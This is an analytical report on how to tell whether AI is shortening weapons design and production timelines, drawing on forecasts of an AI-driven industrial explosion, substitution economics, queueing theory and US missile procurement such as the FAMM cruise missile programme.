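# Observable indicators that AI is compressing physical engineering and production timelines

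## The dispute over what limits a military buildup

A military buildup is a sustained rise in the number of weapons and other equipment that a state's forces have ready for use. Part of the work is intellectual, such as choosing a layout, running simulations, writing software and planning production. The rest depends on physical throughput, the rate at which existing plants, machines, workers, test sites and suppliers can turn designs into finished goods. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the intellectual work, and several forecasters expect future systems to do nearly all of it, but they disagree about how much sooner the weapons would arrive.

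If an AI system could produce an excellent missile design in a few days, how long would an air force wait for several thousand missiles? The published answers differ mainly over what would run short once good designs were plentiful.

### What would run short

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts a fast buildup in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He assumes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, and imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers. Some would work on weapons, producing a century's worth of advances in military technology in under a decade. Once the same systems solve robotics, labour would be fully automated, economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and multiplying robot factories would give the leading state "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". Aschenbrenner concedes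 that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down", and he does not estimate how long the factories would take to build.

His historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The coalition had already built and issued its better sights, sensors and guided bombs. The example therefore shows the value of a lead in fielded equipment, but not how quickly a lead in designs can produce one.

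In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do at a competitive cost, could also control robots. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could then double its physical output roughly every year. Growth would be slower at first, because few autonomous robots exist today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects several years to pass before the economy's overall production doubles for the first time, and about four before electricity generation does. Prices of physical goods would rise in the meantime, as investors bid for machinery and construction workers.

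Binder also calculates that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a couple of years to bring "complete dominance". Four times the production is a large advantage, but most of that dominance would have to come from better weapons or from growth much faster than Binder calculates.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar accept the general direction but expect a slower start. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note, they argue that physical growth will begin later than growth in AI capability and be slower at first. Physical tasks are harder to automate, partly because data on them is expensive to collect. Robot technology also improves more slowly than AI chips and algorithms. A developer can run millions of copies of a newly trained AI system at once, but building millions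 of robots takes years. A complex factory currently takes one to two years to build, by their estimate.

In the first phase Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI systems would direct human workers through phones and sensors and reorganise whole plants, without any robots. They estimate a roughly tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying three rough factors: about 2 for workers who perform more like today's best, about 3 for better-run firms and about 2 for office staff who move to manual jobs. Their forum summary, *The industrial explosion*, places this rise "within a few years". The estimate is loose. The factor of 3 comes from the gap between top and average companies, and part of that gap may be due to better machines, which advice to workers cannot supply. If Davidson and Hadshar are right, plants should begin to produce far more with much the same equipment, and this evidence could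 appear early. In their account, autonomous factories take over and growth accelerates only after this phase.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy aerospace engineering officer, considers the same prospect from the buyer's side in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He describes a sequence in which a battlefield observation prompts an idea, laboratories establish the science, engineers produce a design, testers confirm its performance, factories build it and units receive it. Skilled human intelligence, he argues, is now the scarcest input at every step. AGI would make it abundant, and the binding constraint (the input whose increase would most raise output or shorten delivery) would move to laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks that send back combat data. Lavelle thinks the tempo of innovation could then shift from decades to weeks for a state that has prepared.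 He advises expanding test capacity now and keeping flexible factories busy with large, steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons. He gives no figures, but his argument implies that as AI multiplies designs, waits for engineering work should become measurably shorter and queues at test ranges and factories measurably longer.

The fast forecasts and Lavelle's warning agree more than their tone suggests. Binder expects a shortage of machine tools, and Davidson and Hadshar allow for the time that factories take. The main disagreement is over how long the shortage would last. Lavelle's bottleneck would last only a few years if robots can soon build factories and more robots. Otherwise it would limit the whole buildup. Binder answers the objection that some tasks will resist automation by arguing that if people were still needed for one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it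 required more workers. That addresses a shortage of labour but not testing, because his model covers production but not how many flights a new missile must make before an air force will rely on it.

Another doubt is how much the extra weapons would achieve. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) thinks the gains from being first are easy to overstate. Nuclear arsenals would still deter direct attacks on a great power's core interests, and opponents adapt. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting. Any system that gives one side an edge becomes the other's main target, and few such systems survive for long against a capable enemy. An army built around AGI would therefore need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply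 would limit its effectiveness. On this argument, monthly output relative to monthly losses matters more than the size of the initial arsenal.

None of these authors follows a particular weapon through to delivery. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) identifies the same gap in AI forecasting generally. It proposes picking and defining a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and how much of it there is, and then estimating how long development would take or what resources it would need. Epoch AI has more exotic machines in mind, such as interstellar probes, but the method suits a small cruise missile just as well.

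### From a requirement to volume production

A weapon passes through six stages on its way to an arsenal. An outsider can, at least in principle, date the end of each.

| Stage | It ends when | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | the buyer fixes range, payload, price and method of launch | later changes to the requirement |
| Design | engineers release a record complete enough to build from | days from requirement to release |
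| First article | the buyer accepts the first unit from the intended production process | design-to-first-article time, counted from the fixed requirement |
| Qualification | the responsible authority approves the part or system for use | tests per month and the share passed at the first attempt |
| Factory ramp | the line holds its planned output at acceptable quality | time to rate, counted from the decision to build or expand the line |
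| Volume production | the buyer has accepted the quantity it ordered | accepted deliveries per month and unit cost |

The US Air Force's Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM) is a real example. The service wants a cruise missile that has a range of 250 to 500 miles and costs about $218,000, compared with more than $1.3 million for its existing, stealthier type, according to *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (Scanlon, 2026). Fighters and bombers would carry some of the missiles, and cargo aircraft would drop others on pallets. In July 2026 the Pentagon signed framework agreements with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5 Technologies.

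Anduril's entry, the Barracuda-500, shows how long the middle stages can take even for a simple weapon. The pallet-launched version made its first successful flight test in September 2024 and has flown dozens of times since, according to an Anduril press release quoted in The War Zone's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years*. Twenty-two months after the first flight, the Department of War (the US Defense Department) announced the agreements as a way to complete testing and qualification. Anduril aims to begin deliveries in 2027.

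The example also shows why the starting date needs to be chosen carefully. Anduril was flying its missile before FAMM first appeared in an Air Force budget proposal, for fiscal 2026. Measuring from the start of the programme would credit it with speed that the company had achieved earlier with its own design. The version for fighters and bombers had not yet flown in July 2026, so versions of the Barracuda-500 are at different stages.

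Stages can also overlap. The total duration depends on the critical path, the chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, and managers shorten it by running other work in parallel. Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.3* (2026), a contractor may buy materials or start production before the government approves its first article, normally at its own risk. An official can authorise limited early production if the delivery schedule requires it, or waive the first article test for a supplier that has already delivered the same or similar goods. So a schedule may be shorter because someone accepted more risk, even if no single step got faster.

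Here, "first article" means the first unit from the intended production process, checked against the design requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration's purchasing guidance, *First Article Approval and Testing* (2016), and NIB's glossary entry, *First Article* (2025), also include preproduction or sample models. Under that broader definition, a hand-built sample could count, and we would learn nothing about the factory from its date. The defence-procurement reference site AcqNotes is closer to the definition used here. It describes first article tests as checks on a random sample from the first production lot, which establish that the manufacturing process, equipment and procedures work.

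Qualification is the testing and evidence needed to show that a part or system performs and lasts before it is approved for use. A first article test checks whether a particular plant can make it correctly. According to AcqNotes, a significant change to the manufacturing process or the addition of a second manufacturer calls for repeating the first article tests. The procurement rules also list changed specifications as a reason to require them. An AI system that improved a missile every week could therefore make the factory repeat these tests again and again, and a government that opened ten new plants would have to prove the process at each one.

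The factory ramp is a production line's increase in output from its first units to its planned rate. For FAMM, the Air Force has said it wants nearly 28,000 missiles in five years, an average of about 5,600 a year, and Anduril says the service intends to buy as many as 8,000 a year from all suppliers combined. At 8,000 a year, a million missiles would take 125 years. Making a million each year would require about seven doublings of that rate, which would take seven years at Binder's pace of one doubling a year, once the doubling had begun. Interceptors and cruise missiles are different products, and a government can convert civilian factories faster than a whole economy grows. Still, the comparison translates Aschenbrenner's "millions" into a production capacity and a date that observers can check.

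### A design, a prototype and a delivered weapon

Most reports of AI speeding up weapons work concern the early stages. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, described Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that its laboratories had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives the time from "code to cone" as five months. The agency claims that the vehicle took about one-seventh of the time and one-fifteenth of the cost of a conventional one, according to 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle*. Aerospace Testing International reports that printing the structure took less than six days, so at least 95% of the five months went on other work. The teams released a half-scale version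 from a balloon over Utah, and NNSA (2026) calls the project a proof of concept.

Venom, an uncrewed aircraft from Mach Industries and the 3D-printing company Divergent, went from concept to flight-ready prototype in 71 days. 3D Printing Industry's *Divergent and Mach Deliver Venom Flight-Ready Prototype in 71 Days* quotes a Pentagon official for the figure. That is impressive for a new airframe, but Mach reused avionics and simulation from systems that had already flown, so it is a poor estimate of how long an entirely new weapon would take. Divergent's chief executive promises thousands of airframes a year, but this is still a plan.

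A design record, which consists of drawings, models, parts lists and simulation results, shows that a team expects the weapon to work. A prototype shows that at least one example can exist and perhaps fly, often after skilled staff have fixed ill-fitting parts by hand. A delivered weapon has come off a production line, passed the buyer's acceptance checks and reached a unit that can use it. AI could cut the time to a design record almost to nothing and leave the date of the thousandth delivery nearly unchanged. Suppose a missile took 71 days to reach a prototype, as Venom did, and then more than two years to go from first flight to first delivery, as the Barracuda did. Cutting the 71 days to one would shorten the total time by less than a tenth. That fraction is only illustrative, because some of those two years went on budgets and contracts, and AI may also speed up the analysis of tests.

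Tracking a buildup therefore requires both leading indicators, which change before output does, and lagging indicators, which change afterward. For missiles, purchases of test rounds and production machinery are leading indicators, and accepted deliveries are a lagging one. The Department of War planned to start buying test missiles for FAMM's ground-launched counterpart in June 2026, before buying more than 10,000 production missiles over three years from 2027. Leading indicators give earlier warning but are less certain. The FAMM agreements, for example, are not orders, and contracts will follow only if the missiles pass validation and competitive selection and Congress funds them. The price is also unsettled. Airforce Technology's *DoW disclose conditions for FAMM missile production next year* gives a budget of $12.6 billion for 28,000 missiles, or $450,000 each, about twice the advertised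 price.

Zone 5's Rusty Dagger is further along, since the company has confirmed that deliveries to Ukraine have begun. The company plans to be able to build more than 2,500 missiles a year by the end of 2027, according to Báo Mới's *Tên lửa giá rẻ 'Con dao găm rỉ sét'*, a Vietnamese report that draws on The War Zone. The report also mentions a batch of 840 missiles scheduled for delivery to Ukraine in October 2026 under the programme that produced the Rusty Dagger. A count of how many arrived, and when, would be a lagging indicator in the strict sense.

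## How to tell which input is the constraint

A count of delivered missiles shows whether output has risen, but not which input had been limiting it. To find the constraint, an observer has to predict how much a change in each input should change the total, then compare the prediction with what happens. Predictions about durations come from the critical path, while predictions about quantities depend on how easily intelligence can substitute for machines, plants and test ranges.

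### What a faster design stage can save

Suppose that work taking up a share p of a programme's total time becomes s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The new duration is (1 − p) + p/s of the old one, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run when extra processors can share only part of its work.

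In a hypothetical 72-month programme, design takes 24 months, so p is one third. If design becomes ten times faster, it takes 2.4 months and the programme takes 50.4, an overall speed-up of about 1.4. Cutting design time to zero would save only another 2.4 months, bringing the programme to 48 months and the speed-up to 1.5. Doubling the speed of everything after design, with design still taking 24 months, would also bring the programme to 48 months.

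The share p should cover all the intellectual work on the critical path, which can differ from the length of the design stage. After design, engineers also analyse test flights, correct software after failures and plan the production line. If this work took up 12 of the 48 later months and AI made it ten times faster too, the programme would take 39.6 months. An observer who looked only at the design stage would underestimate AI's effect.

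The opposite error is to count all the time saved on design work that runs alongside something slower. Suppose testing cannot begin without a new test stand, which takes 20 months to build from the day the programme starts. Making design ten times faster then shortens the programme by only four months, to 68 months, because testing still has to wait for the stand.

Development also goes in loops, in which engineers build a missile, fly it, learn from the result and change the design. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a similar loop in AI research, where each improvement helps researchers make the next. In the model, more research effort speeds up progress only to a limit, which depends on how long it takes to turn an improvement into a better system. The parameters are illustrative and the subject is software, but the same delay affects hardware. If a missile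 needs six rounds of flight testing and each round takes three months to build and fly, the rounds will take 18 months even if every redesign takes an afternoon. A simulation good enough to remove three of the rounds would save nine months.

### How far intelligence can replace plant

The critical-path formula holds the later steps fixed, but given time, a manufacturer can respond to cheap intelligence by changing them, for example by simulating some tests or scheduling its machines better. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, to measure how readily one input can replace another. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to machines, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of intelligence to machines by σ%. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, and substitutes when σ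 is above 1.

A constant-elasticity production function turns σ into a prediction about output. Let I stand for intelligence, K for physical capital (machines, plants and test ranges) and Y for output. With equal weights on the two inputs,

Y = (½·I^r + ½·K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the function simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/I + 1/K). If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Increasing intelligence tenfold raises output to 1.82. With unlimited intelligence, the term 1/I falls to zero and output reaches 2K, double the starting level. After that, only more physical capital can raise output.

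The answer changes a great deal with the elasticity. The table gives output relative to its starting level, with physical capital held fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the intelligence | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no limit |

An elasticity above 1 can describe weapons production only over a limited range, in which better planning gets more out of existing plant, because it implies that intelligence can make up for any shortage of plant. At an elasticity of 2, for example, the function gives a positive output even when K is zero, but no amount of planning can produce missiles without a factory.

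The function also shows how a constraint moves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of an input by the percentage change in output that follows a 1% change in it. At a substitution elasticity of 0.5, an extra 1% of intelligence adds 0.5% to output at the starting point. After a tenfold increase in intelligence, another 1% adds only 0.09%, and after a hundredfold increase, 0.01%. Intelligence may have been a constraint at the start, but plant is clearly the binding one by the end.

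Equal weights are an assumption too. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a ceiling that works for any weights. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of total cost, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

as long as σ is below 1 and nothing else changes. A share of one half and an elasticity of 0.5 give the doubling in the table. If intellectual work made up only a fifth of a missile's cost, unlimited intelligence would raise output by just 25% at the same elasticity.

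### What economists have found about substitution

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They report that estimates for capital and labour are almost always below 1, averaging about 0.3 in one review and ranging from 0.4 to 0.7 in recent studies. They argue that these figures are upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also move tasks from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are. Cognitive labour earns about a third of US national income. Their formula implies that making it infinitely productive would raise US output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple output at 0.75.

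The history of computers gives some support to the view that computing complements other inputs. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. We would expect this of complements, because an input that becomes abundant loses value when the others stay scarce. The same measure could work for weapons. If intelligence complements factories and equipment, engineering's share of a missile's total cost should fall as AI spreads, even while engineers and their software do far more work.

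*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is more optimistic about partial automation. It cites a review that finds elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labour in the United States. If intelligence accounts for half of costs, output can rise to at most 1.8 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.45, and about 100 times at 0.87. Published estimates therefore vary too widely to show whether a buildup would be fast or slow. They also measure capital and labour, and nobody has shown that they apply to intelligence and missile plants.

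Another difference matters more for a buildup. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, when AI takes over some tasks, the workers and equipment that performed them move to the remaining tasks. If AI makes productivity practically infinite on half of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, their formula gives a fourfold rise in output, compared with a twofold rise in Jones and Tonetti's. Which figure is more accurate depends on how easily the workers and equipment can move. An engineer can learn to assemble missiles within months, as Davidson and Hadshar expect office workers to do, but retraining engineers does not add furnaces or test ranges. For the first year or two of a buildup, the lower figure seems the safer guide. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that infinite productivity is a simplification. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation could raise output at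 most tenfold.

They do not regard physical capital as a fixed limit, because an economy can build more of it. They ask whether AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year and think scarce physical inputs are unlikely to prevent this. They point out that China's economy sustained growth of around 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15% at its fastest, so 30% is only double a rate that has already occurred. Growth of 30% a year is fast for a national economy, but a stock of plant growing at that rate takes more than two and a half years to double, which is slow for a government that wants ten times as many missiles within three years.

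Economists have also tried to measure substitution in AI research, where AI already does some of the work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to measure how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as staff became more expensive relative to computing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, which means the two inputs are easy substitutes. When they instead measured the physical input as the number of experiments a developer could run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

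The evidence is thin. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and assumed that every developer used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Still, the reversal suggests that the result can depend on how the input is measured. The price of a flight test can rise as weapons become more complex, just as an experiment on a larger AI model needs more computing power. An observer could therefore find easy substitution when measuring physical input by spending on tests, but none when counting full-scale flights.

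Cunningham and colleagues suggest simply asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A missile maker could answer the same question about engineers and test flights. The answers would show which input is scarcer now, but they would be little help in estimating the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, doubling intelligence raises output by 25% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and managers' guesses are not accurate enough to tell these apart. It would be better to ask about a tenfold increase, for which the corresponding figures are 34% and 333%.

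Some of the disagreement comes from untested assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines cognitive and physical research inputs with an elasticity of exactly 1 and gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of US research spending. Ten times the cognitive input then produces five times the research effort, and effort can grow without limit. With the same 70% share and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited intelligence would raise research effort only 3.3 times. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of the task, or the value of a little more of it, also does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such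 bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will not speed up until AI has removed the vast majority of them. None of this work measures the elasticity for weapons, so an observer has to look for the constraint more directly.

### Why work piles up in front of the constraint

A queue is the most visible sign of a constraint. Under Little's law for queues, which John Little proved in 1961, the average amount of work in progress in any steady system equals the average rate at which work arrives multiplied by the average time each item spends there. If a test range receives ten missiles a month and each spends three months there, the range will have 30 on hand. Anyone who knows two of these numbers can calculate the third, which helps when a company publishes its deliveries and inventory but not its delays.

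Now suppose AI doubles the number of missiles ready for testing to 20 a month, and the range can fly only 12. The queue grows by eight a month. A year later 126 missiles are on hand, and the newest will wait more than ten months. Designers have doubled their output, but flights have risen by only a fifth. Stages after the range receive little extra work and may stand idle for part of the month. A queue before a stage and idle time after it suggest that the stage is the constraint.

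Waiting times rise well before a facility is completely full. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals, random test lengths and a single test stand, the average time from arrival to completion equals the average test length divided by the share of time the stand is idle. If tests take one week on average, the average time to completion is five weeks at 80% use, ten weeks at 90% and twenty weeks at 95%. A test range that is idle one day in ten can therefore still delay a programme badly.

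Queues can mislead. AI can generate thousands of designs that no buyer wants, and a queue of these doesn't show that test ranges are in short supply. Managers who know that a range is full may also hold work back in an earlier department, where the queue is harder to see. An observer should therefore count only items that a buyer has committed to test or purchase, and track them from the moment they are ready. A later section covers actual backlogs and capacity use.

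Shorter waits do not always increase output. A factory that delivers 200 missiles a month and has 1,600 in progress takes eight months to make each one. If AI scheduling halved that time by cutting the waits between workstations, the number in progress would fall to 800. The factory would have less money tied up in parts, and design changes would reach the troops four months sooner. But it would still deliver 200 missiles a month unless the slowest workstation also became faster.

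### When the delay is institutional

A missing budget, an unsettled requirement or a pending official approval can hold up a programme even when designers and factories are ready. The Air Force's cheap cruise missiles, for example, still need funded orders. Suppose such delays take up 12 of the 48 months after design in the 72-month programme. Removing them would save 12 months, half of the 24 that instantaneous design would save, without any new machine or algorithm.

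Erdil and Besiroglu treat institutions mainly as a source of regulation. Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems or forbid the use of AI for certain work without human supervision. If people must make the key decisions, those decisions cannot be automated, and they limit output as a physical bottleneck would. Erdil and Besiroglu still think regulation is unlikely to prevent very rapid growth. They note that from the 1780s to the 1840s England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving, but smugglers defeated the bans. They also expect the promise of military advantage to weaken any agreement to hold AI back.

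Erdil and Besiroglu's argument concerns whether rules can hold for decades. A weapons programme has a different problem because the government is also the customer. Rivalry gives the government a reason to hurry, but a factory can't deliver missiles the government hasn't ordered. A delay of one or two budget years would hardly affect their conclusion about the century, but it could take up most of the time available for a buildup.

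The three possible constraints lead to different predictions.

| What to observe | If intelligence binds | If physical throughput binds | If institutions bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where work waits | requests for designs, software and analysis wait for engineers | finished designs and parts wait for machines, materials or test slots | tested weapons and ready suppliers wait for money, a fixed requirement or approval |
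| Use of plants and ranges | low, because too little work is ready for them | high at the slowest stage, often with overtime | low, although designs are ready |
| What becomes more expensive | engineers' time | machine tools, materials and test slots | neither, and suppliers advertise spare capacity |
| Effect of much faster design | deliveries come earlier and output rises | designs accumulate and output barely changes | proposals accumulate and output barely changes |
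| Effect of more machines or test slots | little | output rises once the new capacity works | little, and the new capacity also stands idle |
| Effect of a large funded order or a faster approval | little until more designs are ready | longer queues and higher prices | output rises quickly from existing plant |

A single row is rarely enough to identify the constraint. Faster design leaves output unchanged both when plants are full and when approvals are slow, so an observer also has to know how busy the plants are. Idle plants can mean a shortage of designs or a shortage of orders, and an observer can distinguish these by where the queue is. Rows about effects are more informative than those about conditions, because they describe what happens when someone changes one input. Other things often change at the same time, and a later section addresses separating their effects from AI's.

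Which input is the constraint can also depend on the time period. Suppose a missile factory runs day and night and has a three-year backlog. Physical throughput limits its output this year. But if the factory is small because the government bought only a few missiles a year for the past ten years, that physical limit has an institutional cause. A large order today would barely change this year's deliveries but would greatly increase deliveries three years from now.

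### When intelligence makes the plant itself more productive

Intelligence and physical throughput overlap more than the table shows, because an AI system can relax physical limits without adding machines. It can simplify a missile so that it needs fewer hours of machining, replace a scarce alloy with a common one, or plan maintenance and deliveries so that machines are idle less often.

A machine's monthly output of accepted parts equals the hours in the month, multiplied by the share of those hours it works and the share of parts that pass inspection, divided by the hours each part needs. For example, a machine that works half of a 720-hour month, needs three hours per part and has a 90% pass rate produces 108 accepted parts. If AI helps to raise its working time to 75%, cut machining to two hours per part and lift the pass rate to 95%, it produces about 256. If each missile needs one of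 these parts, the plant has enough of them for about 2.4 times as many missiles.

Some of these gains are capped, because a machine can't run more than 100% of the time and no more than 100% of its parts can pass. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about AI research, where software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. Full use and perfect quality would raise the machine's output from 108 parts to 240, or 2.2 times. Any further increase has to come from designs that need less machine time, which may have to be requalified.

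*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology in AI research. It lets AI do more of the tasks it can already perform, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks are complements, reducing that share is the way to remove a bottleneck. In a factory, better scheduling gets more castings out of a scarce furnace, whereas replacing the casting with a folded sheet of metal removes the need for the furnace. The next slowest stage then becomes the constraint. If the engine supplier can deliver only 150 engines a month, a plant with 256 sets of machined parts will still finish only 150 missiles that month.

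The decisive measure is accepted output per unit of plant and time, such as accepted missiles per month for each production line or each million dollars of equipment. It captures any help that AI gives to the factory, and it stays flat if faster design merely lengthens a queue. The measure is useful only if the missile's performance and the buyer's acceptance standard stay the same and the observer accounts for extra shifts, since a plant that moves from one shift to three may triple its output with no help from AI.

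The same measure can test Davidson and Hadshar's forecast of a tenfold rise in physical output, with better workers and better-run firms contributing about a factor of six. In the constant-elasticity function with equal weights, even unlimited intelligence can raise output sixfold only if the elasticity is at least 0.72, well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. In the invented plant, perfect machine use and perfect quality would raise output by a factor of 2.2. To reach a factor of six, the plant would also have to cut the machine time per missile to little more than a third of its current level at every stage that would otherwise become the constraint.

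## Time from design to first article

An observer can measure accepted output per production line only after the line exists. Design-to-first-article time can show earlier whether AI is speeding up development. It runs from a fixed requirement to an accepted first article. Most of the impressive figures that companies and laboratories publish cover a shorter period.

### What starts and stops the clock

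Suppose an air force fixes the range, payload, price and launch method of a new cruise missile in January 2027. A hand-built prototype flies in September. The engine burns more fuel than the designers expected, so in January 2028 the air force cuts the required range from 500 miles to 400. In September 2028 it accepts the first missile from the production line.

Suppose a programme's required range is cut from 500 to 400 miles after 12 months, and the first flight takes place eight months later. The design-to-first-article time is 20 months. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise eight months from requirement to first flight, and the programme office could reach the same figure by restarting the clock when the range changed. An observer should keep the original starting date and record the 100-mile reduction beside the result, because a rival that took 22 months and flew the full 500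 miles may have done the better engineering.

Reused parts also shorten the time. A missile that takes its engine, seeker and warhead from an older type leaves little to design, so the fair comparison is with an earlier missile that borrowed about as much. Counting new parts is a poor measure of reuse, because one new engine can need more work than a hundred new brackets. The share of engineering hours spent on new parts would be better, but companies rarely publish it. Work that a company did before the requirement existed, as Anduril did on the Barracuda-500, causes a similar problem, which an observer can address by also recording the date of the earliest known work on the design.

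### What acceptance involves

The Federal Acquisition Regulation has two standard contract clauses for first articles, one for tests by the contractor and one for tests by the government. Each sets a deadline for the contractor to submit its report or article and another for the contracting officer to reply. The officer can approve the article, approve it conditionally or reject it. A conditional approval must state what the contractor still has to do, and after a rejection the government can require the contractor to repeat some or all of the tests. The measured time from design to first article should therefore end at full approval. An optional version of the clauses requires the contractor to make the first article and the production units at the same facility, which rules out a sample from the development workshop.

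Aerospace manufacturers also use AS9102, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, for first article inspection. An inspector takes a part from the first production run and checks it against every requirement in its design. The results go on three forms. The first identifies the part and any smaller parts inside it. The second lists the materials, special processes such as heat treatment, and functional tests. The third lists every dimension or other characteristic with its permitted range and measured value. If a measured value is out of range, the manufacturer has to correct the problem and inspect that characteristic again.

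Inspection cannot replace testing, because a missile whose parts all match their drawings can still miss its target if the drawings are wrong.

After a change, AS9102 allows a partial inspection that covers only the affected characteristics. A new process or manufacturer can trigger one, as with first article tests, and so can a new tool, a new machine program or a two-year gap in production. A government that reopens lines dormant that long for a buildup will have to inspect again even if the design hasn't changed. An AI system could number the characteristics on a drawing and fill in most of the forms within minutes, but someone would still have to make the part and measure it.

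### What the 12-year average covers

The usual baseline for US weapons comes from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The average expected time for major programmes is now just over 12 years from the official start to initial operational capability, when some units have received the weapon and can operate and maintain it.

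That endpoint comes long after a first article. By then the contractor has usually finished development and testing and built enough weapons for a unit, and the service has trained people to use and repair them. The portfolio also includes aircraft carriers, submarines and satellites, so the average is a poor guide to how long a cheap missile takes.

The headline figure of "over 12 years" mostly reflects forecasts for unfinished programmes. GAO gives an average of 132 months for the 43 programmes that have reached initial capability and 149 months for 17 that have not. The average across all 60 is about 137 months, or 11.4 years. The forecasts may be too optimistic, because eight programmes postponed tests, production decisions or other steps in the past year without officially moving the final date by more than a year, and six more have not yet set a new date.

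Delays have several causes, including immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. The Pentagon's fast-track route aims to finish programmes within five years, but 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with technology that was not ready. The F-15EX fighter started on that route with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle programme did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after joining the route, and several of them were immature.

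Some of the lost time went to intellectual work that better AI could plausibly have helped with. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of design instability. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling the control system for GPS satellites, a largely software project, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO does not break down the 12-year average into design, testing, manufacture and waiting, so it can't be used to calculate how much time faster design would save.

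The average would also be slow to change if programmes became faster. If a programme began today and reached initial capability in a record five years, it would join the completed group in 2031 and lower the average from 132 months to about 130, assuming the group was otherwise unchanged. An observer could detect an improvement much earlier from individual durations, provided they also checked what each programme delivered. For example, the Navy's air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile finished its fast-track effort ahead of schedule but without producing a usable weapon, and the Pentagon has since cancelled it.

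### The T-7A's early first flight

Boeing's T-7A, a jet trainer for the US Air Force, shows how far apart the endpoints can be. Boeing designed it with the Swedish company Saab before current AI existed, using detailed 3D computer models. Boeing says the aircraft took 36 months to go from firm concept to first flight, which took place in December 2016. But Boeing had built that aircraft as a prototype to win a competition, and the Air Force did not award the contract for 351 trainers until September 2018.

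The first T-7A built under the contract flew in June 2023, six and a half years after the prototype did. It is the earliest aircraft that could plausibly count as a first article. The Air Force first expected initial capability in 2024 but moved the date to 2027 after problems with the ejection seat and flight-control software, among others. In July 2026 GAO still included the T-7A in its reviews of programmes generally between the start of development and early production.

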